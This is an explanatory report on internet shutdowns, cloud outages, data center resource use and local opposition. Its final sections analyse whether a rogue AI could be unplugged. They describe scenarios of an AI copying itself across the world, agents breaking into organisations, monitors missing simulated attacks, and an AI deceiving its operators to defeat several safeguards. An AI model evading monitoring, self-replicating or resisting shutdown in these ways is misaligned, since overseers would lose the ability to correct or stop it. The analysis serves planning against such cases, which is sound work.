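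At first even phone calls and many domestic services failed. Iran has spent years building a national network that lets banks and local apps run without outside connections, and the authorities restored parts of it before reconnecting the public to the global internet. Some people got around the blackout with smuggled Starlink satellite terminals, which the authorities tried to jam. A second near-total blackout began on February 28, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and lasted for weeks.

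Iran could do this because all its international traffic passes through a few state-controlled gateways. In 2012 Renesys counted how many companies in each country had direct connections abroad. Sixty-one countries had only one or two, so their governments could disconnect them with a couple of phone calls. Thirty-two countries, including the United States, had more than 40. A government's legal power over providers also matters. Egypt had several private providers, and they all obeyed the government. An American president would have to give orders to far more companies, and many of them would go to court.

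Connections can also be concentrated in one place. Much of Egypt's traffic passed through a single telephone exchange on Ramses Street in Cairo, near the protests. On July 7, 2025, a fire in that building killed four people, disrupted internet and phone service across Egypt and halted trading on the stock exchange. In APNIC's worldwide data, the fire appears as a disturbance in the routes of four Egyptian networks.

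### When one company fails

Since 2021, three accidents have each stopped services that people all over the world rely on, without any government giving an order.

On October 4, 2021, a Facebook engineer ran a command meant to measure spare capacity on the private network linking the company's data centers. The command disconnected all of them, and a bug kept the program meant to catch such errors from stopping it. Facebook's DNS servers were in smaller buildings elsewhere and still worked. But Facebook had designed them to withdraw their own BGP routes if they lost contact with the data centers, on the assumption that something was wrong at their location. They all did this at once, so phones could no longer look up facebook.com, instagram.com or whatsapp.com, and services with about 3.5 billion users were down for about six hours. The outage also disabled the engineers' remote tools, so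 the company had to send people to the data centers, where tight physical security slowed them down.

Amazon's outage on October 19 and 20, 2025, began in northern Virginia with DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on. Two copies of a program were updating the database's DNS entry, which other computers use to find its address. One was running late and wrote an old version over the new one. The other then deleted the old version as out of date, which left the entry blank. The database still worked, but other computers couldn't find it. Engineers restored the entry in under three hours. By then so much work had piled up that Amazon had trouble starting new servers, and it took about 15 hours for everything to return to normal. The outage affected Snapchat, Signal, Fortnite and several British banks, among other services. The website Downdetector received more than 17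 million reports of problems, involving over 3,500 companies.

Cloudflare's outage followed on November 18. The company sits between visitors and roughly a fifth of all websites, and it regularly sends its machines an updated file that helps them recognize bots. A change to database permissions duplicated many of the file's entries. The file became too large for the program that read it, and the program crashed on machines worldwide. Because only some of the new files were faulty at first, the network kept recovering and failing again, and Cloudflare's engineers initially suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and the last problems ended after nearly six.

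None of these accidents broke the routing system, and websites that didn't depend on the failed company were still reachable. The three companies had much more concentrated control over their own services than anyone has over BGP or the root of the DNS. The root server operators run different software so that they won't all fail together, whereas Cloudflare sent the same file to every machine, which is usually efficient but exposes them all to the same fault.

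Routing is also becoming somewhat more concentrated. APNIC found that the average path between networks got shorter again in 2025 and described this as a trend toward "increasing centrality". Amazon's main network alone announces about 5% of the IPv4 addresses in use.

These outages also help explain why so many people draw the internet as a hub. On November 18, Cloudflare's failure blocked the usual way to reach X, ChatGPT and Claude, though the AI models were still running in their data centers. Someone who found all three down, then tried Downdetector and found it down too, could reasonably have concluded that the internet was broken.

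### A global shutdown against a rogue AI

Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, wrote the November 2025 paper because people kept proposing extreme ways to stop an AI without working out whether they could be done. "Could we actually do that?" Vermeer wondered, according to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026). In the paper's scenario, an AI has copied itself to computers around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. Nothing close to this has happened so far. Vermeer considers what the United States could do quickly and alone, leaving out local measures such as cutting power to a data center.

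One way to shut down the internet would be to do to the world what Egypt did to itself. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew their routes at the same moment, most of the internet would become unreachable. The American government would need control of nearly all of them, but many are foreign and there isn't even an agreed list. Other networks' monitoring systems would detect the change and might automatically reverse it or filter it out. Smaller networks would also still exist, and an AI that controlled some of them might set up routes of its own. (Vermeer says that about 200,000 networks would have to withdraw their routes for a complete shutdown, which is more than twice as many as APNIC can see.)

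Vermeer also considers attacking the certificates that some networks use to check whether BGP announcements are genuine. Five regional registries, including APNIC, are at the top of this system. Revoking the certificates of the big backbone companies could cause other networks to reject those companies' routes. The effect would be limited at present because few networks use the strictest form of checking. The attack would become more effective as more networks adopted it, so this security measure also makes routing somewhat more centralized.

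Shutting down the DNS wouldn't stop computers from communicating, because they can use numerical addresses instead of names, and an AI could save a list of those addresses beforehand. The DNS may look easier to shut down because nine of the 12 root server operators have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. But even if all 12 agreed, stored answers would keep names working for a day or so. Today's agents would probably struggle more than the one Vermeer imagines, since they usually reach their models through domain names and would stop until they or someone else entered the numerical addresses.

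Vermeer judges that physically disconnecting everything is impossible in any useful amount of time. It would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and private cables and satellite links would remain. Disabling the 10 or 20 biggest exchange points and the main groups of submarine cables could probably disrupt most traffic. That would slow a rogue AI, but a copy of it in Texas could still communicate with a copy in Ohio.

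All these methods contain the AI without removing it. Somebody would still have to find and delete every copy, and organize the search without the internet. Meanwhile, banks, power companies, emergency services and armed forces would lose systems they depend on. Iran's government could accept some of that damage because it had a domestic network to fall back on and wanted to stop its citizens from organizing. A government fighting a rogue AI would need people to organize as well as possible.

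Vermeer looked only at what one country could manage at short notice, so the paper doesn't prove that nothing could be done. With plans and agreements made in advance, many countries could each take smaller steps on their own territory, which Vermeer thinks would be more likely to work than one drastic step by the United States. The paper's other main conclusion is that preventing such a crisis matters most, because the available remedies are so poor.

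Vermeer's two other options look no better. One is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Even then, data center walls might protect the computers inside while power grids failed around them. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack and respond.

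The last option is to fight the AI with other software. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would track down and delete the rogue AI's copies. Vermeer considers such tools more promising than the other options but highly speculative, since a program capable of beating a rogue AI might be just as hard to control. Ideally the vermin would have a kill switch so people could remove them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch first.

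## Data centers: what they do, what they consume and what the public believes

Data centers are the most visible part of AI. More and more people live near one, and in November 2026 voters in dozens of American towns decided whether to allow new ones. Data centers also support video, card payments and cloud storage, so a new one isn't necessarily for AI.

*How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) cites counts of data centers in the United States that range from 1,479 to 4,982, partly because people disagree about what qualifies as one. Companies such as Google and Amazon run the largest data centers, which have at least 5,000 servers each. These held about 20% of all data center capacity in 2018 and 48% in 2025.

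### Inside the building

The servers that run AI contain chips called accelerators. Most are GPUs, though Google designs its own accelerators. Fast network links join the chips, and other links connect the data center to the internet.

Almost all the electricity that enters the chips turns into heat, which fans, pumps and water have to carry away day and night. Engineers measure this overhead with a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE):

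PUE = electricity used by the whole building ÷ electricity used by the computers.

Google's average is 1.09, so 100 megawatts of its computers need about 109 megawatts in total. According to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a single AI campus can draw hundreds of megawatts, enough for a mid-sized city. That power arrives from the grid over high-voltage lines. If the supply falters, other sources take over in turn:

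| Backup | When it takes over | How long it typically lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | Within a fraction of a second | A few minutes |
| Flywheel, which some sites use instead of batteries | Immediately | Seconds, until its diesel engine starts |
| Diesel generators | Usually within a minute | One to three days on stored fuel, longer with deliveries |

The generators have to run the cooling too, since the servers would soon overheat without it.

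Backup systems sometimes fail, and they don't protect against a fire or a cut network cable. Companies therefore normally spread a service over several sites, which also puts the servers closer to users. If one site goes down, routing software sends its requests to copies of the model at other sites, if they have room. Google keeps spare machines running for this purpose and for sudden increases in traffic. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that these machines account for about a tenth of the electricity used to answer a typical question to Google's chatbot. A training run is harder to move because it needs thousands of chips working together. If its site fails, the run usually stops and later resumes from the last saved copy.

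### When data centers leave the grid

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a high-voltage power line in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. Automatic equipment kept switching the line back on in case the fault had cleared, so the voltage nearby dipped six times in 82 seconds. The longest dip lasted 66 milliseconds.

*Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes an incident in which about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all from data centers, disappeared from the grid. The data centers had switched themselves to backup power; the utility hadn't disconnected them. Many had controls that count voltage dips. Typically, three dips within a minute make such a building leave the grid and stay off until someone reconnects it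 by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off at that moment and didn't return for hours.

The sudden switch was mainly a problem for the grid. Power plants were now producing more electricity than customers were using, which raised the voltage and frequency, and operators had to bring the voltage back down.

It happened again on a larger scale at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, according to the American Public Power Association. After another line failed in Northern Virginia, data centers drawing almost 3,000 megawatts switched to backup power. The sudden drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group of data centers to switch too. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, saw demand fall from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. It was the largest such event in PJM's history, but the grid kept working.

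In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), Shalin Savalia, a data center power engineer at Amazon, points out that switching to backup power looks like a success from inside the building because the computers keep running. Grid operators would prefer data centers to stay connected through short dips. Federal regulators have ordered the first mandatory standards by the end of 2026, and rules about staying connected through dips are expected in 2027. Anyone trying to stop an AI by cutting off its electricity would have to deal with the same backup systems.

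### What a billion prompts use

Elsworth and colleagues, who all work at Google, measured what it takes to answer questions to the company's Gemini chatbot. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, less than a television uses in nine seconds. It also consumed 0.26 milliliters of water, or about five drops. To get the water figure, they multiplied the electricity used by the computers by the water Google's data centers consume per unit of electricity:

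(0.24 − 0.02) watt-hours × 1.15 liters per kilowatt-hour ≈ 0.25 milliliters.

The 0.02 is the building's overhead, and rounding explains the small difference from 0.26. Now suppose people send a billion such prompts a day:

- 0.24 watt-hours × 1 billion = 240 megawatt-hours a day, or a steady 10 megawatts
- 0.26 milliliters × 1 billion = 260,000 liters, or 260 cubic meters a day

The water would fill about a tenth of an Olympic swimming pool. The median large data center in Cooley and Shimabuku's figures consumes somewhat more, about 330 cubic meters a day.

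Ten megawatts is tiny compared with what the industry uses. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. That is an average of nearly 22,000 megawatts. Much of the difference comes from work unrelated to chatbots, but the ten-megawatt figure also leaves out a lot of AI.

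One problem is that the median can't be used to calculate total energy use. Elsworth and colleagues chose it because a few very demanding prompts would distort the average, but a total has to include those prompts. If 90 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and ten use 10 watt-hours each, the median is 0.24 watt-hours and the average is about 1.2. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts gives only about a fifth of the total.

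The measurement also covers only text prompts. An agent may call its model hundreds of times for one task. At 0.24 watt-hours per call, 300 calls would use 72 watt-hours. The real figure could be much higher because each call may include a long record of the work so far.

The water used in training is also excluded. UC Riverside reports an estimate that training GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, consumed about 700,000 liters, less than the billion daily prompts would use in three days. But GPT-3 came out in 2020, and developers now train models with far more computing power.

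Finally, Google counted only the water consumed at its data centers. Many power plants also use water for cooling, and chip factories need it too. Studies that Cooley and Shimabuku cite put this indirect consumption at 2.4 to 12 times the direct amount. If that range applied to Google, the total would be about 900 to 3,400 cubic meters instead of 260.

Google's figures are also more than a year old. The energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in the previous year, so a simple question may well use less now. Total demand is still growing because people use AI more and for more demanding tasks. Smith and colleagues expect data centers to use 11.8% of American electricity by 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%.

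### Five drops or a bottle?

Many people have heard that every question to ChatGPT uses a bottle of water. The blogger Andy Masley, in *I might have found the specific way*, traces the claim to a *Washington Post* article that relied on calculations by Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside. It is the highest of several published estimates:

| Who made the estimate | Water | What it covers |
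|---|---|---|
| Google, 2025 | 0.26 ml | Median Gemini text prompt, data center only |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2025 | 0.3 ml | Average ChatGPT prompt, with no method given |
| Ren's team, for GPT-3 | 10–50 ml | Medium-length answer, including water for electricity |
| Mistral AI, 2025 | 45 ml | A 400-token answer, from a life-cycle study |
| Ren for the *Washington Post*, 2024 | About 500 ml | GPT-4 at an average American data center |

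Masley thinks the last figure was 50 to 250 times too high. Ren has since agreed that it is too out of date to use for today's chatbots. Ren now estimates that an average prompt uses about 15 milliliters, including water used away from the data center. At that rate, a bottle would cover about 33 prompts.

*The Real Water Cost of Artificial Intelligence*, an Indiana Geological and Water Survey flyer about saving water, still gives the old figure of 16.9 ounces, or one plastic bottle, for a single conversation with ChatGPT. That could be right for a very long conversation, but not for a short question such as how to boil an egg.

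Google's figure of five drops of water can mislead people in the other direction. Ren was among the experts who disputed it, according to PC Gamer's *They're just hiding the critical information*. In CASW's *Uncovering the tangled story behind AI's water use*, Ren says that the different estimates "can be correct within their own context" but that comparing them directly means little.

### The error in *Empire of AI*

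In the 2025 book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao wrote about Cerrillos, a community near Santiago, Chile, that had resisted a proposed Google data center. Hao claimed that the center could need "more than one thousand times the amount of water consumed by the entire population" (quoted in WIRED, 2025).

Masley questioned this, and Hao (2025) investigated and published a correction. A Chilean government document had labeled the residents' water use in liters when the figures were really in cubic meters, which are 1,000 times larger. The corrected comparison is:

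- Google's proposal: up to 169 liters a second, or 5.33 billion liters a year
- the roughly 88,000 residents in 2019: 5.10 billion liters
- 5.33 ÷ 5.10 ≈ 1.05

Dividing the original figure by the population would have exposed the error, because the result is only about two-thirds of a cup of water per person per day for drinking, cooking and washing. The corrected figure is about 159 liters per person per day, which is plausible for a city.

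The new wording is that the data center "could use more water than the entire population". Masley had objected to that comparison too, because the 169 liters a second was the most Google would be allowed to take. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Masley estimated actual use at about 22% of the city's use. Hao declined to reduce the figure because experts don't agree on how much to subtract and companies can ask for a larger allowance later.

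I think "could use" is fair. Among the 65 sites that Cooley and Shimabuku examined, the largest annual water withdrawal was 1.41 billion gallons (5.34 billion liters), almost exactly the maximum in Google's proposal. But the median was 44 million gallons, about 3% as much.

Hao's second correction concerned the difference between withdrawing water and consuming it. A data center withdraws water from a river, a well or the public supply. It consumes the part that doesn't return to the source, most of which evaporates. The book had predicted that AI would "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons a year by 2027, but the estimate was for withdrawals. The typical site in Cooley and Shimabuku's data consumes 74% of what it withdraws, while some consume as little as 10%, so confusing the two can produce a large error.

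### Small shares and local strain

American data centers accounted for about 0.2% of the country's freshwater consumption in 2023, according to Masley, whom Willison quotes in *The AI water issue is fake*. Dotson gives higher figures: 66 billion liters of direct consumption and 800 billion liters of indirect consumption. Together, these would be nearly 0.5% of the country's total, which is still small.

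But a national percentage doesn't measure the strain on a town that is short of water. Cooley and Shimabuku found that three-quarters of the water withdrawn by the 65 sites they studied was drinkable, and most of it came from municipal systems. Data centers use the most water on hot days, when everyone else needs more too. A town has to build pipes and treatment plants for the day of highest demand, so an annual average understates the burden. Danelski reports an estimate that data centers will require $10 billion to $58 billion of new water infrastructure, depending on how fast they grow.

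Developers are also putting more of these projects in places with fewer resources. About 87% of existing American data centers are in urban areas, but more than two-thirds of planned ones are in rural areas. Bloomberg found that two-thirds of the data centers built or in development since 2022 were in areas of high water stress.

Electricity use is just as uneven. In 2023 data centers took almost 26% of Virginia's electricity but less than 3% of New York's.

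Cooling a data center with air saves water on site but usually takes more electricity, so a power plant elsewhere may use more water. Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) describes work by two Harvard researchers who treat cooling water and power plant water as separate problems. A town council can set rules about a data center's cooling, but it usually has no say over a distant power plant.

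### Do data centers raise electricity bills?

Data centers can raise or lower electricity prices, depending on whether the grid has enough spare capacity to supply them. Suppose a utility has costs of $100 million a year and sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours, so it has to charge 10 cents for each. A data center then buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours a year. If existing plants and lines can supply them for an extra $10 million a year, the price falls to 8.8 cents, because the fixed costs are spread over more kilowatt-hours. If the utility has to spend an extra $50 million a year, the price rises to 12 cents.

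For years, the first case was more common. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Have Data Centers Caused Electricity Rate Increases?* reports on a study by EPRI, a research institute that utilities help to fund. EPRI concluded that data centers slightly lowered average American electricity rates between 2015 and 2024. Virginia had smaller increases than average despite its many data centers, while prices in California rose 40% from 2019 to 2024, which EPRI attributes mainly to wildfires. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also found that growing demand had tended to lower a state's electricity prices.

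Not all studies have reached the same conclusion. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, mentions a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in electricity rates in some counties after their first data center arrived.

The clearest evidence of higher costs comes from PJM, whose region includes Virginia. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to commit to being available in a future year, and utilities pass the cost on to their customers. Howland (2026), in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, reports that the market's independent monitor attributed to data centers $6.3 billion of the latest auction's cost and nearly half of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions. PJM serves about 67 million people, so $6.3 billion comes to roughly $94 each, though businesses, including data centers,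 pay part of it. E3 attributed about half of an earlier jump in PJM's auction prices to growing demand and the rest to other causes, such as plant closures and changes to the auction rules.

Most of the reassuring research covers years only up to 2024. Storrow (2026), in *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*, suggests that 2025 may have been a turning point, when data centers began to outgrow some regional grids. People in PJM's region who blame data centers for part of a higher bill are therefore probably right, though it is probably wrong to blame them for most of a higher bill in California.

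### What people want near their homes

Pollsters have asked Americans whether they would support a data center in their own area:

| Pollster | When | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research | December 2025 | 36% | 32% | 32% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | 21% | 49% | 30% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | March 2026 | 24% | 65% | 11% |

The first row comes from *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025), a survey of registered voters, most of whom had heard little or nothing about new data centers. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens and found that 31% strongly opposed a data center nearby. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked specifically about an AI data center.

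The two polls from early 2026 are closer than they look, because Annenberg counted people who were neutral while Quinnipiac reported only support, opposition and no opinion. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed in Annenberg's survey and 73% in Quinnipiac's, compared with 47% in December. Opposition probably grew over the winter, but the December poll used a different kind of sample, which may explain some of the change.

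Quinnipiac also asked opponents about three possible reasons, and 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. It didn't ask them about land, tax breaks, distrust of the companies or fear of AI itself, so the poll doesn't show how common those reasons were. Of the people in favor, 77% cited job creation. They may be disappointed, since many of the jobs are in construction and end when the building opens.

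On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026) reports that voters decided against data centers in all but one. The result was much more lopsided than any of the polls, partly because such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized.

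News reports describe mostly practical objections to data centers. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists energy bills, land use and the effect of AI development on the economy. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution, which Black environmental organizers had campaigned against for years.

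Some objections rest on wrong figures, such as the belief that each prompt uses a bottle of water or the original claim about Cerrillos. The broader objection about water doesn't depend on either, because a town's pipes and wells may be too small for a new data center. Industry representatives also make a doubtful comparison. They often cite a Virginia study to argue that most data centers use no more water than a large office building, but Cooley and Shimabuku found that large data centers withdraw far more than most commercial buildings.

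Other objections have little to do with consumption figures. Neighbors can tell whether noise from cooling fans and generators keeps them awake, whatever the national averages are. Some people would rather keep a field as farmland, and statistics can't refute that preference.

Distrust also has some basis, since companies publish so little about individual sites that Cooley and Shimabuku could find water figures for only 65 worldwide. In Texas, people also resented the tax breaks. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites a projection that the state's sales tax exemption for data centers will cost nearly $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, said rural voters understood that the people closing their schools for lack of money were "also giving billions to data centers".

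Some people who fear AI itself may have voted against data centers, but we can't tell how many from the polls or the reports. A town that rejects a data center avoids its noise and water use. Rejecting it has much less effect on what AI can do, because the company can usually build somewhere else.

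## Whether a dangerous AI could simply be unplugged

If an AI started attacking hospitals or power stations, why wouldn't people just unplug it? Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) calls this one of the most popular what-ifs about rogue AI, and the question has some basis in fact.

An AI model does nothing unless a computer runs it. That computer needs electricity and chips with enough memory, plus a network connection if the model is to affect anything outside the building. People own all of these and can take any of them away. The chips are especially hard to replace because very few companies make them. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a 2024 paper by researchers from universities and industry, including OpenAI, that called computing power for AI "detectable, excludable,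 and quantifiable", meaning that governments can find the chips, deny them to somebody and count them.

Many data centers have a red emergency power-off button that lets firefighters cut all the electricity to a computer room, including the supply from the batteries.

Vermeer, the RAND scientist who found no good way to stop an AI that had spread around the world, is far more confident about stopping one at a single site. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Vermeer as saying that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial. You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer also thinks local action could be enough for the kinds of incident that have happened so far.

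For the plug to work, though, five things have to be true:

- Somebody notices that the AI is doing harm.
- They know where it is running.
- No other copy is running somewhere else.
- Somebody has the authority to switch it off.
- That person is willing to do it.

### Noticing the problem and finding the machine

When AI agents attacked Hugging Face, the company noticed but couldn't shut them down, and it didn't know whose they were. It blocked them from its own systems, but that protected only Hugging Face. The company that could have shut the agents down hadn't noticed the attack.

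OpenAI has since changed its procedures. Axios reports that a second AI will read the agents' written reasoning and alert staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but it is easier to design monitoring that would catch a break-in after studying how it happened.

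Anthropic tested the monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, by running 40 simulated attacks ten times each. The monitor caught eight of the attacks in every trial, 12 in only some trials, and 20 in none. The results show that a company can watch its AI closely and still miss a lot, but they don't show how often the monitor would catch a real attack, because Anthropic designed these attacks for the test.

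Once people know which model is responsible, they still have to find the computers running it. This is easy if the developer runs the model itself, but harder if the model runs somewhere else, because running a model takes much less computing than training it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, that the sites able to run a model are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have trained it.

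### Copying a model and running it

Suppose a model has a trillion weights, and each takes up one byte. Someone wants to copy it over a link that carries 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data center:

size = 1 trillion weights × 1 byte = 1 terabyte

copying time = 8 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

The same copy would take about 22 hours over a home connection of 100 megabits per second. The model would also fit on a portable drive.

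However, the weights don't do anything while they are stored on a drive. To run the model at a useful speed, somebody has to load them into the memory of AI accelerators, with room left over for the conversations. A large server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of this memory, which is just about enough. It costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and draws around 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as eight American homes. An office computer with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold less than 2% of the weights.

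When people say that an AI could "copy itself", they may be thinking of very different things:

| What somebody copies | Rough size | What the copy can do |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's notes | Kilobytes | Nothing until a model reads them |
| The program that runs an agent's loop | Megabytes | Send requests to a model, if a model is available |
| The weights of a small open-weight model | Tens of gigabytes | Run on a good laptop |
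| The weights of a trillion-weight model | A terabyte | Nothing until somebody loads them onto a large AI server |

A closed model's weights stay with its developer and the cloud companies the developer has contracts with. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that customers who use the model over the internet never receive the weights. An agent built on a closed model could therefore break into computers on every continent and still depend on one company's servers for each decision. The models behind the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running on OpenAI's machines. If a company stops processing such agents' requests, they all stop at their next step, though someone still has to repair the damage they have done.

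A closed model can end up beyond its developer's control in two main ways. Somebody could steal the weights, or the developer could license them to another company that runs the model itself.

People have already made copies of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall them. Anyone running a copy can switch it off, but only on their own machines. If a criminal gang uses an open-weight model for attacks, the police can stop them by seizing the gang's servers. The model will still be on thousands of other computers, where most people are probably using it for something harmless.

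### The comparison with computer viruses

People who doubt that anyone could unplug an AI often compare it to a computer virus. The Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, ILOVEYOU spread by email in 2000, and WannaCry locked computers in British hospitals in 2017. In each case, unplugging one infected machine left the others infected. The comparison holds for published AI models, because a model is also a set of files and nobody can delete every copy once its developer has published it.

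Comparing a large AI model to a computer virus ignores the difference in size. The Slammer worm of 2003 was 376 bytes long and reached most of the computers it could infect within about ten minutes. A trillion-weight model is more than 2.5 billion times as large. A virus can also run unnoticed on almost any computer because it needs so little memory and processing power. The large model would use the full capacity of an expensive server, and the owner would probably investigate why the server had stopped doing its normal work.

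Smaller models narrow this gap. Willison (2026) describes running a Qwen model with 27 billion weights on a laptop. At one byte per weight, that is 27 gigabytes, which is an enormous download for a virus, but ordinary equipment can handle it. Such models are less capable than the best closed ones, but they keep improving, so the virus comparison will probably become more accurate.

Viruses also show that people can end an emergency without destroying every copy. WannaCry looked for a certain web address and stopped if the address existed. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address on the day of the outbreak, and the worm largely stopped spreading. Copies turned up for years afterwards but did much less damage because many people had fixed the flaw it used.

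An AI may not contain a web address that defenders can use to stop it. The comparison with a worm also understates the danger of AI in one respect, because a worm follows its author's instructions, while an AI agent can try something else when defenders block its first attempt.

### Three weeks without Fable 5

A company can switch off a closed model within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026. On June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government believed that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

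The government restricted access to the model through an order to Anthropic, without anyone cutting a cable. Rozenshtein thinks the most likely legal basis was export control law, which lets the Commerce Department impose a license requirement by letter with immediate effect. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model. It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, but Anthropic obeyed the order before arguing against it.

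The government lifted the order on June 30, and access returned the next day. During the shutdown, Anthropic tested whether other models could do what had alarmed the government. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same software flaws, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which a letter to an American company could not shut down. Switching off one model removes a capability only if no other model has it. Anthropic had a reason to play down the danger because it wanted its product back, but others could check its findings.

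CEPA, a think tank that works on relations between the United States and Europe, argues that the shutdown hurt the people who defend computer systems, though the government had meant to stop attackers.

The episode was an easy test of the unplug argument. The government knew which company to write to, the company obeyed, and the models didn't resist. The order also restricted who could use the models, so Anthropic didn't have to erase the weights or even stop its American staff from running them.

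### Six responses, with the power grid last

Colgan and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the developer can't or won't help. They set out six responses to an AI that has escaped human control, starting with the most precise:

| Response | Who would have to act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the AI | The developer or the company using the model | The AI's activity is hidden, or nobody is watching closely enough |
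| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its passwords and accounts | The developer or a cloud company | It has access that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on equipment that the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the building | The data center's operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has been compromised |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect the building | Internet providers, exchange points and the building's operator | There are many connections, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
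| 6. Cut off electricity from the grid | The utility, the grid operator or the government | Backup power keeps the computers on, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Companies already sell tools for some of the early steps in shutting down an AI. Axios describes Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch, which can stop a single request, one agent or a whole company's account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs to work. Salesforce, which has an interest in selling the tool, claims the stop order holds even if the agent tries to get around it.

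Grid disconnection is the last resort because it is the least precise response and does the most collateral damage. Many data centers rent space to dozens of companies, so cutting the power to stop one AI would affect everyone else in the building. It might not even stop the AI, since backup generators could keep its servers running for days.

Colgan and colleagues imagine a case where someone might still want a blackout. A medium-sized company licenses a closed model, adapts it into an agent for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and starts extorting money. The company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. Under the license, the model's developer has no control over the agent or the hardware, so it can't switch either off.

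It may seem unlikely that five responses would all fail at once. Suppose each fails one time in five, and the failures have nothing to do with one another. The chance that all five fail is then

0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 0.03%.

Colgan and colleagues object that the failures would be connected, because an AI capable of deceiving its operators could cause several of them. If, for illustration, there is a 1% chance of facing a system that can defeat all five safeguards, the overall chance of failure is slightly over 1%, about 30 times as high. Adding a sixth safeguard of the same kind would barely reduce it.

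### What electricity law allows

The white paper's main legal finding is that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power to a rogue AI. If the companies involved didn't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. Heatmap News explains that the laws governing the grid weren't written for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial building, or for a building whose computers could harm people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but copying a large model can take 13 minutes, so the AI could already have been copied elsewhere by then.

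Electricity law is mostly about keeping the power on. *Allocating Electricity* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes the American system as based on a utility's duty to serve every customer in its territory. The federal government has emergency powers, but *The President and the Power Grid*, in the Michigan Law Review, explains that the main one lets the Energy Department order temporary connections of power plants and transmission lines during a war or an emergency.

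The department used that authority on data centers in May 2026. According to Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* (2026), it authorized the grid operator PJM to make them run their backup generators as a last resort before or during rolling blackouts. This is roughly the opposite of unplugging an AI, because the computers would stay on while more grid electricity was left for other people.

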